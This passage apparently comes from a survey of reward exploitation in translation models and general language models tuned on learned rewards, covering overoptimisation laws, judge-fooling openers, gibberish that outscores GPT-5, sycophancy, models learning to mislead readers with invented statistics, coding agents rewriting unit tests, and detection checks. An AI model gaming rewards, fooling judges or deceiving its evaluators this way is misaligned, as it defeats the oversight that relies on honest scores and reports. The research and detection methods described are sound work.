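When two rewards have standard deviations of 5 and 1, their correlations with the combined reward are 0.98 and 0.20, and training almost ignores the second. The paper's method, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward before adding them, so both correlations become 0.71. In the Chinese experiment, it reduced the share of non-Chinese outputs to 5.6%. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation did not help (70.7% of outputs were non-Chinese), because the more variable reward still dominates the sum.

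Simply adding a large penalty for text that a detector does not identify as Chinese worked even better on this fault. With the penalty, ordinary GRPO produced only 1.2% non-Chinese output. GPT-4o-mini, a language model that played no part in the tuning, preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 72% of the time with the penalty, compared with only 33% without it. Balancing the rewards makes exploitation less rewarding but does not fix the flaw in the readability score.

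The English outputs pass the second and third tests. On the first test, the English sentence gets a higher total reward than the Japanese one, but the Japanese sentence isn't fully correct because it has people working "from homework".

A fall in BLEURT doesn't by itself establish exploitation here, because the developers asked for simpler language. With the Japanese model Sarashina, ordinary GRPO lowered BLEURT from 0.66 to 0.62, but GPT-4o-mini chose the result over the untuned model's translations 66% of the time. That looks more like a trade-off between two legitimate aims than exploitation.

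### Invented text that no simple rule catches

Language and length are easy to check, but neither check would catch the fault that the reward in *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) led to. *RIVAL* studied Chinese-to-English translation of subtitles from real videos, which were full of colloquial speech. Its reward model was a large language model trained to score translations from GPT-4o, used as good examples, above translations from Qwen2.5-7B, used as weak ones. It ranked the two correctly 99.5% of the time.

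Tuning Qwen2.5-7B on this reward with GRPO raised the reward steadily, and the length of the outputs looked normal, but the model began to add content that was not in the source. GPT-4o's ratings of the translations improved at first, then got worse while the reward continued to rise. After the first round of tuning, the average rating was 3.26, better than the untuned model's 3.13 but worse than the 3.46 of a model trained by the simpler method of imitating GPT-4o's translations.

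The 99.5% accuracy is misleading because it was measured only on the original translations. Telling GPT-4o's output from an untuned Qwen model's may require little more than recognising each model's style. As tuning changed the Qwen model, its translations looked less and less like the weak examples, and the reward model had not been trained to judge this new kind of text, a problem Li and colleagues call distribution shift.

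To fix this, they retrained the reward model after each round, using the current model's translations as the new weak examples. The rating rose to 3.68 in the second round but fell to 3.53 in the third, while the CometKiwi score kept rising slightly. For news translation, they also trained the reward model to predict BLEU. Over three rounds of English-to-Chinese training, BLEU rose from 34.8 to 39.4 with this addition and fell from 33.3 to 30.1 without it.

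The subtitles are probably a case of exploitation. The invented text fails as translation, and Li and colleagues report that it received high rewards. But the evidence consists of examples and average scores. The third test requires that the additions became more frequent during the run, and counting them at several points would show whether they did.

### Length bias as an explanation

The QE-only run of Liu and colleagues halved average output length, which suggests that QE metrics may favor short text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias in *Penalizing Length* by joining up to five consecutive error-free translated segments from the same document. On a 100-point scale, MetricX scored the five-segment passages 4 to 8 points lower than single segments, depending on the language, and CometKiwi scored them 1.5 to 5.6 points lower.

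That experiment lengthens the source as well as the translation. Tuning changes only the translation, so the second experiment is more relevant. It used 1,759 pairs of translations, one shorter and one longer, that two professional annotators had each judged equal in quality. MetricX scored the shorter translation higher in 56% of pairs out of English and 52% into English. CometKiwi did so in 50% and 60%, respectively. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a language model prompted to find errors, tended to score the longer translation higher.

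Zhang and colleagues attribute MetricX's bias to its training data, which contains few long translations without errors. Larger versions of MetricX were no less biased. Training the metric to predict errors per unit of length, then converting the predictions back, reduced the penalty on long passages.

A bias this small could still matter under GRPO, which magnifies small differences in reward, but it doesn't explain the collapse. Once Liu and colleagues added a language check, training on the same metric produced outputs longer than the references. MetricX also gave its best score in the gymnastics example to the output with an invented clause, and the COMET-QE model that He and colleagues used rewarded invented advice about whisky. Length bias is at most a minor contributor in these cases.

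### Selecting outputs without tuning

Developers can also use a learned metric only to choose among a model's outputs, leaving the model unchanged. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2022) did this in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*. They drew 1,000 translations of each sentence from a model and applied minimum Bayes risk decoding, the consensus rule described earlier, with BLEURT as the measure of similarity.

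Choosing the output that a learned metric scores highest against the model's own translations could go wrong in three ways. Those translations might be poor substitutes for human references, the metric might be unreliable when it compares an output with them, or the chosen output might be a kind of text that the metric cannot score accurately. The third is the risk in reward exploitation, and only human ratings can rule it out.

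Professional translators rated the English-to-German outputs by counting errors, weighted by severity, so lower scores are better. Beam search scored 2.03 points per segment, two versions of BLEURT selection scored 1.57 and 1.66, and human translations scored 0.39. For German to English, the improvement was smaller, from 0.35 to between 0.27 and 0.30.

The translations looked worse on the automatic measures, however. With the second version of BLEURT, BLEU fell from 34.3 to 25.4 and the translations became much less probable under the model. Human translations are less probable still, because they use less predictable wording. A drop in BLEU of this size is therefore compatible with better translation. The 15% loss when Yan and colleagues tuned on COMET may be harmless for the same reason, but a fall to zero can't be explained this way.

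Selection doesn't meet the second test for exploitation here, because human judges preferred the results. It is safer than tuning largely because the candidates come from an unchanged model. BLEURT's hotel review scores well against almost any reference, so it would probably be selected if it were a candidate. But if the untuned model produces it once in a million samples, it has only a 0.1% chance of being among 1,000 candidates. Tuning removes this protection, because each time an unusual output scores well, the model becomes more likely to produce it again.

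### When tuning reduces hallucinations

Minimum risk training, the method that produced the hotel reviews, can also make hallucinations less common. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) used it to test whether exposure bias helps cause hallucinations.

During likelihood training, the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. This exposure bias may make it rely too heavily on the words already written and too little on the source. If the model gets the first few words of a translation wrong after training, it may continue them plausibly and produce a fluent sentence about something else. The risk should be greatest on unfamiliar kinds of text, where the first words are most likely to be wrong. Minimum risk training avoids exposure bias because it scores whole translations that the model generated.

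Wang and Sennrich trained German-to-English models on medical text and tested them on computing, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Two native German speakers counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. On medical text, 1% to 2% of the translations were hallucinations. The table gives the rates on unfamiliar text. Label smoothing, a common addition to likelihood training, reserves a little probability for words other than the correct one.

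| Training | Beam size 1 | Beam size 4 | Beam size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| The same, then minimum risk | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| Likelihood with label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| The same, then minimum risk | 24% | 26% | 32% |

The reductions at beam size 4, based on 500 translations per system, were statistically significant. Some of the new translations were good. Before minimum risk training, the German for "We found him" was translated as "Do not pass it"; afterwards, it was translated as "We have found it". Other new translations were poor but still related to the source. A line from the Koran about those who deny the truth had been translated as "Do not drive or use machines", evidently a phrase from a medicine leaflet. The new translation was "Do not apply to dleugner", which garbles the German word for deniers.

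On unfamiliar text, hallucination rates also rise with beam size. A wider search for probable output similarly produces more empty translations and more copies of the source on ordinary text.

Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities that the model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. After likelihood training, the model clearly favoured the correct translation only for the first few words. After that, it gave both about the same probability, so its probabilities did not favour returning to the source after a bad start. Minimum risk training widened the gap at the later words. This supports their explanation, but exposure bias can't be the only cause, because at least 24% of the translations were still hallucinations.

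This result differs from the collapses mainly in the score used. Wang and Sennrich used a sentence-level version of BLEU, computed against a human translation of the same source. "Do not drive or use machines" shares almost no words with the reference, so it scores close to zero and training makes it less likely. A detached output of this kind would fail the first test for exploitation. Yan and colleagues used BLEURT in the same kind of training, also with a human reference for each sentence, but the hotel review scored well regardless of the reference. When they used BLEU as the reward instead, no translation direction collapsed.

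Tuning on a learned metric also trains the model on its own translations, so it could bring some of the same benefit before the harm from the reward's flaws outweighs it. This may be one reason quality rose before it fell in some of He and colleagues' runs. BLEU is the safer score, but it needs a human translation of every training sentence. Such translations are scarce or don't exist for the languages in which Liu and colleagues wanted to improve translation.

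## Exploitative outputs in general language models tuned on learned rewards

General language models answer questions, give advice and write text to order. Developers tune them on learned rewards with the same methods they use for translation models. The score often comes from a reward model. To build one, developers show people two answers, y and y′, to the same prompt x, record which they prefer, and train a network to give the preferred answer a higher reward r. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

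P(people prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)))

Tuning on such a reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score can also come from an LLM judge, a language model that compares an answer with a reference answer and accepts or rejects it.

Someone checking a tuned model looks for answers that score well for reasons other than quality, such as bloated answers, stock phrases, flattery and convincing arguments for false claims. Few of these are as obviously wrong as a Korean reply to a request for Chinese, since a good answer can also be long or agree with the user. A single answer is therefore weaker evidence of exploitation than it is in translation, and it matters more whether a trait becomes more common as tuning continues. Wang and colleagues also describe coding agents that rewrite the unit tests meant to check their work, but such tests are programmed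 rather than learned.

### Quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human ratings throughout many tuning runs would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by keeping the highest-scoring of n answers ("best-of-n").

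The gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the two, the gold reward R, measured from its starting level, followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the size of the early gains and β how quickly they fade. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak in gold reward at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at a gain of 1 when n is about 150. Choosing from 60,000 answers would give a gain of only 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

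Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to the proxy's limited training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. Li and colleagues later gave the same kind of explanation for invented text in subtitle translations. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier, although they warn that this may depend on the settings. Their experiment also treats the gold model as correct by definition, so it can't detect answers that would also fool people.

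Later work has extended the result in several directions. Direct alignment methods train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits them as well, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

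σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model cannot raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful K by only about 2.3. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained at least 97% of the variation.

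### Which exploit appears first

These formulas describe average quality and don't predict what the bad answers will look like. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with a small Qwen model that they tuned on maths problems, using LLM judges as the only reward. They calculated the "exposure" of 14 meaningless answer patterns, such as a lone "{":

exposure = responses per training step × share showing the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

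For example, if 1% of 256 responses show a pattern and the judge accepts 75% of them, the exposure is 1.92. This was the lowest exposure at which any pattern spread rapidly in the main runs. Exploitation occurred in 12 of those 36 runs, and in each of them the pattern with the highest exposure spread first. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the right pattern in only six of the 12. The collapse under BLEURT involved the same two factors, since the translation model already tended to write hotel reviews and the metric overrated them.

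Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the model's fine-tuning data. Without planting, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any, and no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. Exploitation also never occurred on easy problems. On hard problems, an accepted trick is often the only rewarded response in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage.

### Padding

Human raters often take length as a sign of thoroughness, and reward models learn to do the same. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites Singhal et al.'s finding that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. Wang and colleagues attribute the extra length in that research to repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases.

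In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), tuning Qwen3-8B with GRPO doubled the average length of its answers on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The paper's method, which rescales the rewards, achieved comparable or better quality with 1,178 tokens, so the extra text was largely unnecessary. But longer answers don't always indicate a flawed reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, traces one form of length growth to the way the training loss averages over tokens, which favours long correct answers over short ones.

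Newer reward models can be biased against longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. The oldest model preferred padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the length bias, more often chose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded.

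Penalising length during tuning can also move the problem elsewhere. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tuned Llama-3.2-3B with the reward

R(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

With λ at 4 or 8, the answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed with λ at 0, so the penalty caused these changes. Liu and colleagues saw a similar side effect in translation, where the fix for additions and omissions created an incentive to copy source words.

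### Stock replies and verbal habits

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered one exploit by accident, described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were tuning a model on reasoning problems, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, when the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving the problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge accepted these openers even though it had both the question and a reference answer.

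Zhao and colleagues then tested the openers on other judges. On a set of questions from many subjects, the share of cases in which each judge accepted an empty reply was:

| Judge | "Thought process:" | A lone colon |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude 4 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Judge retrained on empty openers (7B) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

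The judge in the last row was also trained on 20,000 extra examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labeled "wrong". The opening sentences produced in the collapsed run meet all three criteria for exploitation. They earned the same reward as a correct solution, contained no answer, and became the dominant output as training continued.

Deployed models can pick up milder habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. The company traced this to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned these creatures above answers to the same problem that didn't. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The habit then spread to responses without that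 setting, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's outputs as training data.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it computed the reward, but a score for playful style almost certainly comes from a model. The goblins clearly pass the first and third tests. The second is less certain, because one goblin may not make an answer worse, and the fault becomes obvious only across thousands of answers.

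### Flattery and agreement

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma et al. of preference data from the AI company Anthropic. Human raters were more likely to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising against the resulting preference models sometimes made answers less truthful. Fein and colleagues found that this bias towards excessive agreement, usually called sycophancy, persists in recent reward models. They could reduce biases related to length and hedging by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activity, but this method did not readily reduce sycophancy.

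The evidence that tuning increases sycophancy in particular models is less direct. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. This shows that the problem can reach users, but not that a learned reward caused it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. The paper attributes this to RLHF, but comparing the same model before and after tuning would be a much better test.

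### Meaningless text

Reward models can also give very high scores to text that no reader would accept. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a search for such text. An attacking language model writes an answer, a fixed table replaces each token with another, and the reward model scores the resulting nonsense. GRPO trains the attacker to raise this score, with no KL penalty. In one version, the table shuffles the vocabulary at random. In the other, the reward model's tokenizer decodes the attacker's token IDs, which correspond to different text in its vocabulary.

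They attacked two reward models, including the one that ranked first on a leading benchmark, and compared the scores of the resulting texts with those of GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts. "Wins" is the share of these texts that outscored GPT-5's answer.

| Text | Llama-based reward model: mean score | Wins | Qwen-based reward model: mean score | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
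| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Optimised, other tokenizer | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimised, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

Random tokens scored badly, so the reward models don't simply overrate anything unfamiliar. The high-scoring texts mixed several languages with repeated fragments of computer code. One "story" about a girl and her dog repeatedly included the string "BrowserAnimationModule". Length also affected the scores. In the version with the other tokenizer, the Llama-based model gave an average of about 7 points to the first 1,792 tokens and more than 30 once the text reached 2,048.

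Ordinary tuning is unlikely to find this text because a normal policy almost never writes such strings, even though the judge's side of the exposure formula is very high. Lamparth and colleagues tuned a model on the same Llama-based reward model for 600 steps with a KL penalty. Without the length penalty, the tuned model's factual accuracy stayed at its starting level. The gibberish easily passes the first two tests, but it passes the third only in a search designed to find it.

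### Wrong answers that persuade people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether tuning makes wrong answers more convincing to people. Their model, based on LLaMA-2-7B, read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. They tuned it on two learned rewards, one trained on human judgements of such arguments and the other on general chat preferences. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct.

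| | Reward trained on arguments | Reward trained on chat preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Change in how often readers approved the model's answer | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Change in how often the answer was correct | almost none | almost none |
| Readers' error rate, before → after tuning | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that readers accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

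With the first reward, readers did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after tuning, so they had not become careless. The untuned model's errors were often easy to spot, for instance when it defended one answer and then chose the other. The tuned model argued consistently and supported its wrong answers with selected quotations or invented statistics. One reader approved a wrong answer because of its statistics.

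These answers pass the second test because the dataset's correct answers come from several people who worked without a time limit. For the third test, Wen and colleagues ran a control that rewarded actual correctness instead. Accuracy improved, and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. The evidence for the first test is only indirect, because the results compare average behaviour rather than the rewards for a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

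Reward models' bias toward confident answers probably contributes to this exploit. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it came with "I'm not entirely sure". *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related pattern on a test about marketplace advice. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, but the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

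### Comparison with translation faults

Each of these exploits resembles a fault in translation, but the resemblance doesn't always go deeper than appearance.

| In a general model | Nearest translation fault | Basis for the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Stock reply | Universal output | Evidence: in both fields, tuning led to a text that scores well on most inputs |
| Padding | Oscillatory output | Partly evidence: learned rewards have favoured repetition in both fields, but most padding is varied text |
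| Persuasive wrong answer | Over-generation | Partly evidence: tuning increased invented content in both fields, but no study has compared the causes |
| Echoing the user's opinion | Copying | Analogy only |
| Ignoring the requested task or format | Off-target output | Analogy only |

Copying and echoing both take their content from the input. Classic copying comes from copies in the training data and a wide search, while the research on sycophancy concerns agreement with an opinion, which a model can express in new words. Counting the words shared by prompt and answer would therefore detect copying but probably miss sycophantic agreement.

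The off-target pairing is weaker still. A general-purpose reward model normally sees the whole request, unlike the QE metrics that models exploited by switching language. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, removing the question from the judge's input made the judge much harder to fool. *What Broke & Why* describes runs in which the reward for correct formatting reached its maximum while accuracy stayed at zero. That is nearly the reverse of ignoring the format, and the guide notes that faulty answer extraction can produce the same result.

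Gibberish has no row in the table because what it most resembles depends on the example. Its repeated strings resemble oscillation, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether one string scores well on every prompt, as a universal output would.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The source text fixes what a translation should say, so any content the source doesn't support is suspect, and a translation three times the expected length is almost certainly faulty. An open question, by contrast, has many good answers of different lengths, and the user usually wants new content. Two unrelated sentences should hardly ever have the same translation, but a general language model may rightly give the same short refusal to many harmful requests.

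Having a source also makes human judgement quicker and more reliable. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study had a passage that answered each question, but they couldn't check 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so they relied on the model's arguments. Many everyday questions have no such passage.

The most worrying exploits are relevant, fluent and wrong. Hotel reviews and stock openers are easy to recognise after reading a few outputs, but an answer that addresses the question and cites a plausible, invented statistic can go unnoticed in the same reading. Checkers therefore need evidence from outside the answer, for example from tests on questions with known answers or from experts with enough time to look things up.

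## Which checks on the output text carry over

Anyone who can prompt a model can run checks that need only its output text. Translation research offers five: repeated runs of words, the same output for different inputs, overlap with the input, language identification, and the ratio of output length to input length. Each relies on an assumption about how good and bad translations differ. Tuning a model on a learned reward can make that assumption false, but it can also make a previously poor check very effective.

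### The same output for different inputs

The repeated-output rule assumes that different source sentences rarely share a correct translation, and that a faulty system produces the same wrong sentence more than once. The second assumption mostly fails in ordinary systems. The rule caught only 10 of the 294 hallucinations in Guerreiro and colleagues' German–English test. But after Yan and colleagues tuned a model on BLEURT, two versions of one hotel review made up 689 and 386 of its 3,003 test outputs. The rule would flag at least these 1,075 outputs, about 36% of the total.

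Ordinary hallucinations are rare, and the source affects which one appears. A universal output gets a high reward for every source, so tuning makes it more likely for all of them. Suppose a stock reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under every prompt and a reward 7β above that of every other reply. Before tuning, it would probably not appear among 3,000 replies. The best trade-off between reward and KL penalty multiplies its odds by e⁷, or about 1,100, which raises its share to about 10%, or 300 of the 3,000 replies. This check would miss a bad reply that suits only one prompt, because that reply can gain just as much without ever appearing under a second prompt.

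Anyone who uses the rule on a tuned model should drop the rule's original quality filter, which would limit the rule to the lowest-scoring 1% of outputs, or 30 of the 3,003. If the outputs were scored with BLEURT, the hotel reviews would probably not be among them.

Duplicate outputs don't prove that the reward is flawed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward is enough to narrow a model's outputs, even when several replies are equally valid. Someone still has to read the repeated text and decide whether it is bad.

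### Counting repeated text across unrelated prompts

For a general model, the equivalent check looks for text that recurs across prompts with nothing in common, and compares the counts with those of the reference model:

1. Collect about 1,000 prompts on unrelated subjects, including some that the tuning did not cover. Keep prompts that call for a refusal in a separate set.
2. Sample several replies to each prompt from both models, with the same settings.
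3. Put the text in lower case and replace names and numbers with placeholders. Otherwise, the two versions of the hotel review would count separately.
4. Count how many prompts produce each opening (the first eight words, say), each run of one to five words, and each whole reply. Treat two replies as near-duplicates if they share most of their word runs.
5. List the items whose counts have risen most over the reference model, and read the replies that contain them.

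Repeated sampling matters because, as *SlopBench* (2026) points out, one varied answer is little evidence of whether a model repeats the same forms across its other answers. Prompts from outside the tuning data are useful because a loss of variety can spread beyond that data. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning left a model with fewer different answers than its base model, even on questions it had never solved.

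Counting repeated replies, phrases and single words would catch different exploits. Counting whole replies would catch the hotel review and the empty openers that fooled an LLM judge. It would miss the suffix that Yan and colleagues found with a variant of BARTScore, because the translation before it was different each time, but a phrase count would catch it. A word count would catch ChatGPT's increased use of "goblin", which rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. The counts will also pick up harmless items. For example, OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

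*Antislop* (2025) describes a method for finding and removing overused phrases. The method keeps only patterns that occur under at least three prompts, because otherwise a character's name in one long story could top the list. The paper reports that one version of Mistral Small produced the phrase "eyes never leaving" 102 times across 96 writing prompts.

Rare words can produce spectacular increases by chance. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama on about two million tokens each. "Radar" was up by 2,590%, which the paper considers a likely artefact of the sample size. A simple safeguard is to compute

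(a − b) / √(a + b)

where a and b are the numbers of prompts under which the phrase appears for the tuned model and the reference model. A rise from 3 prompts to 30 gives 4.7, while a rise from 0 to 3 gives 1.7. With thousands of phrases in the comparison, chance alone will push many above 2, so a cut-off of 4 or 5 is more sensible.

*Antislop* compares model output with human text, and this comparison picks up every habit, whatever its origin. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a case in which researchers traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Comparison with the reference model separates such habits from those that reward tuning added, but it can fail if the reference model was trained on an earlier tuned model's outputs. Goblin mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had the "Nerdy"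 setting but had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Checking against both human text and the reference model covers this case.

Legitimate refusals often look alike, so they need a separate comparison. The rate of stock refusals under harmless prompts is more informative. If that rate is higher than the reference model's, the reward may be favouring refusals regardless of the request.

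### Loss of diversity, and exploits that vary their wording

Scores for individual replies can't reveal this kind of narrowing, which shows up only when someone compares many replies. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes runs in which the reward improves, the KL divergence stabilises and each reply scores well, although the model now uses only a small part of its former range of replies.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured output diversity at each stage of training for Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They sampled 16 replies to each prompt on 15 tasks and used sentence vectors to measure how much the replies differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity. Olmo 3 Think reasons in writing before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly.

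| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 |

Fine-tuning on examples caused the largest loss of diversity in both versions, before any reward was involved. The finished model should therefore be compared with the model just before reward tuning, because a comparison with the base model would wrongly attribute most of that loss to the reward. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, is the stage closest to tuning on a learned reward. It reduced diversity by 4 points in one version and 23 in the other. The reinforcement learning stage used rewards that a program can verify, so we can't infer from its small effect how much diversity a flawed learned reward would remove.

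Other work attributes more of the loss of diversity to DPO. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study in which fine-tuning on examples preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, all the answers to a given question meant the same thing for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a factual benchmark. Karouzos and colleagues attribute such differences to the training data. Their Think model learned from the outputs of only two other models, which would narrow its own outputs early.

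Output can improve even as it becomes less diverse. On story writing, differences in meaning fell by 63%, yet an LLM judge preferred the new stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Sixteen identical answers to an arithmetic question are not a problem. Similarity across unrelated prompts is a stronger sign of a problem than similarity between answers to one prompt.

The story-writing results also show that phrase counts can miss repetition in meaning. The Think model's stories became more alike in meaning, while a measure of variety in their wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Someone who counted only repeated phrases would have concluded that the model had become more original.

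An exploit can vary its wording in the same way. Zhao and colleagues later tested ten empty replies on Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in their collapsed run. The replies included punctuation marks and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and on one set of questions the judge accepted each of them at a rate between 25% and 71%. A policy that used all ten equally would give each one only a tenth of the time, but ten large groups of very short replies are still easy to spot. An invented statistic can take thousands of forms and would leave no repeated wording to count, so finding it requires comparing meanings or checking facts.

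### Repeated runs of words within one output

The repeated n-gram rule relies on faulty translations repeating themselves more than their sources do. Some rewards strengthen this pattern. BARTScore, for example, led to long strings of "Mallorca!". Other rewards lead to faults the rule doesn't catch. The hotel review that BLEURT led to repeats no four-word sequence, so the rule would pass all 1,075 copies.

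The rule would also pass most of the doubled translations that a small Qwen model learned to write in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A typical run of four words occurs twice in a doubled translation and once in the source, but the rule needs a difference of 2 to flag an output. A better measure for this fault is the share of the output that repeats earlier text, which is about half for a doubled translation of any length.

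That measure also works for general models, with the reference model's replies to the same prompts as the baseline. Code, tables and song lyrics contain legitimate repetition, so they need a separate count. The check will miss most padding, because padded answers usually restate a point in new words. Heavy repetition can also arise without any reward. In a 2026 study of multilingual reasoning described below, fine-tuning on example solutions alone made one model so repetitive in Japanese that its accuracy on a maths benchmark was just 7.7%.

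### Overlap with the input

A translation should share few words with its source, apart from names and numbers. Tuning can exploit a QE model that does not penalize this overlap. Liu and colleagues report that a QE model gives a perfect score to a translation that simply repeats the source sentence. Such copies are easy to catch, but paraphrases in the source language are harder.

Liu and colleagues' gymnastics sentence and its English paraphrase share 19 of 36 distinct words, or 53%, just above the half that Ott and colleagues' rule requires to flag a copy. A slightly freer paraphrase would pass that check. A language detector would catch either paraphrase, and He and colleagues treated copying as a kind of wrong-language error.

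Checking for overlap with the prompt carries over worst of the five checks. Users constantly ask general models to edit, summarise, quote or debug text in the prompt, and good replies reuse much of that text. Overlap can also miss flattery, the most similar exploit, because flattery usually rewords the user's opinion. The check remains useful for narrower requests, such as "explain this in your own words", but there is little evidence that reward tuning makes general models copy their prompts.

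### Length

The length of a translation depends mostly on the length of its source, so an unusual ratio between the two is suspicious. Tuning can make such ratios more common. Liu and colleagues' outputs were too short when they used the QE reward alone and too long once they added a language check. A length check can also catch repetition, which He and colleagues counted as a length error.

An open question has no natural length, so the counterpart for a general model is

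length of the tuned model's reply / length of the reference model's reply to the same prompt

There is good evidence that reward tuning changes this ratio. The previous section described one run that doubled the average length of answers to chat prompts and another that cut solutions to fewer than 30 tokens.

Average reply length can stay the same even when some replies become drastically shorter. If the reference model writes 1,000 tokens per reply, and tuning shrinks 10% of replies to 20 tokens while the rest grow to 1,109, the average is still about 1,000. A better check is to sample the reference model twice, find the range that contains 99% of the length ratios between its own replies, and count how many of the tuned model's replies fall outside that range. An unchanged model would have about 1% of its replies outside it.

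Longer replies may be better, so an unusual length ratio is only a reason to read them. A normal ratio doesn't rule out invented content, which the subtitle translations in *RIVAL* gained while their length looked normal.

### Language identification and mixed languages

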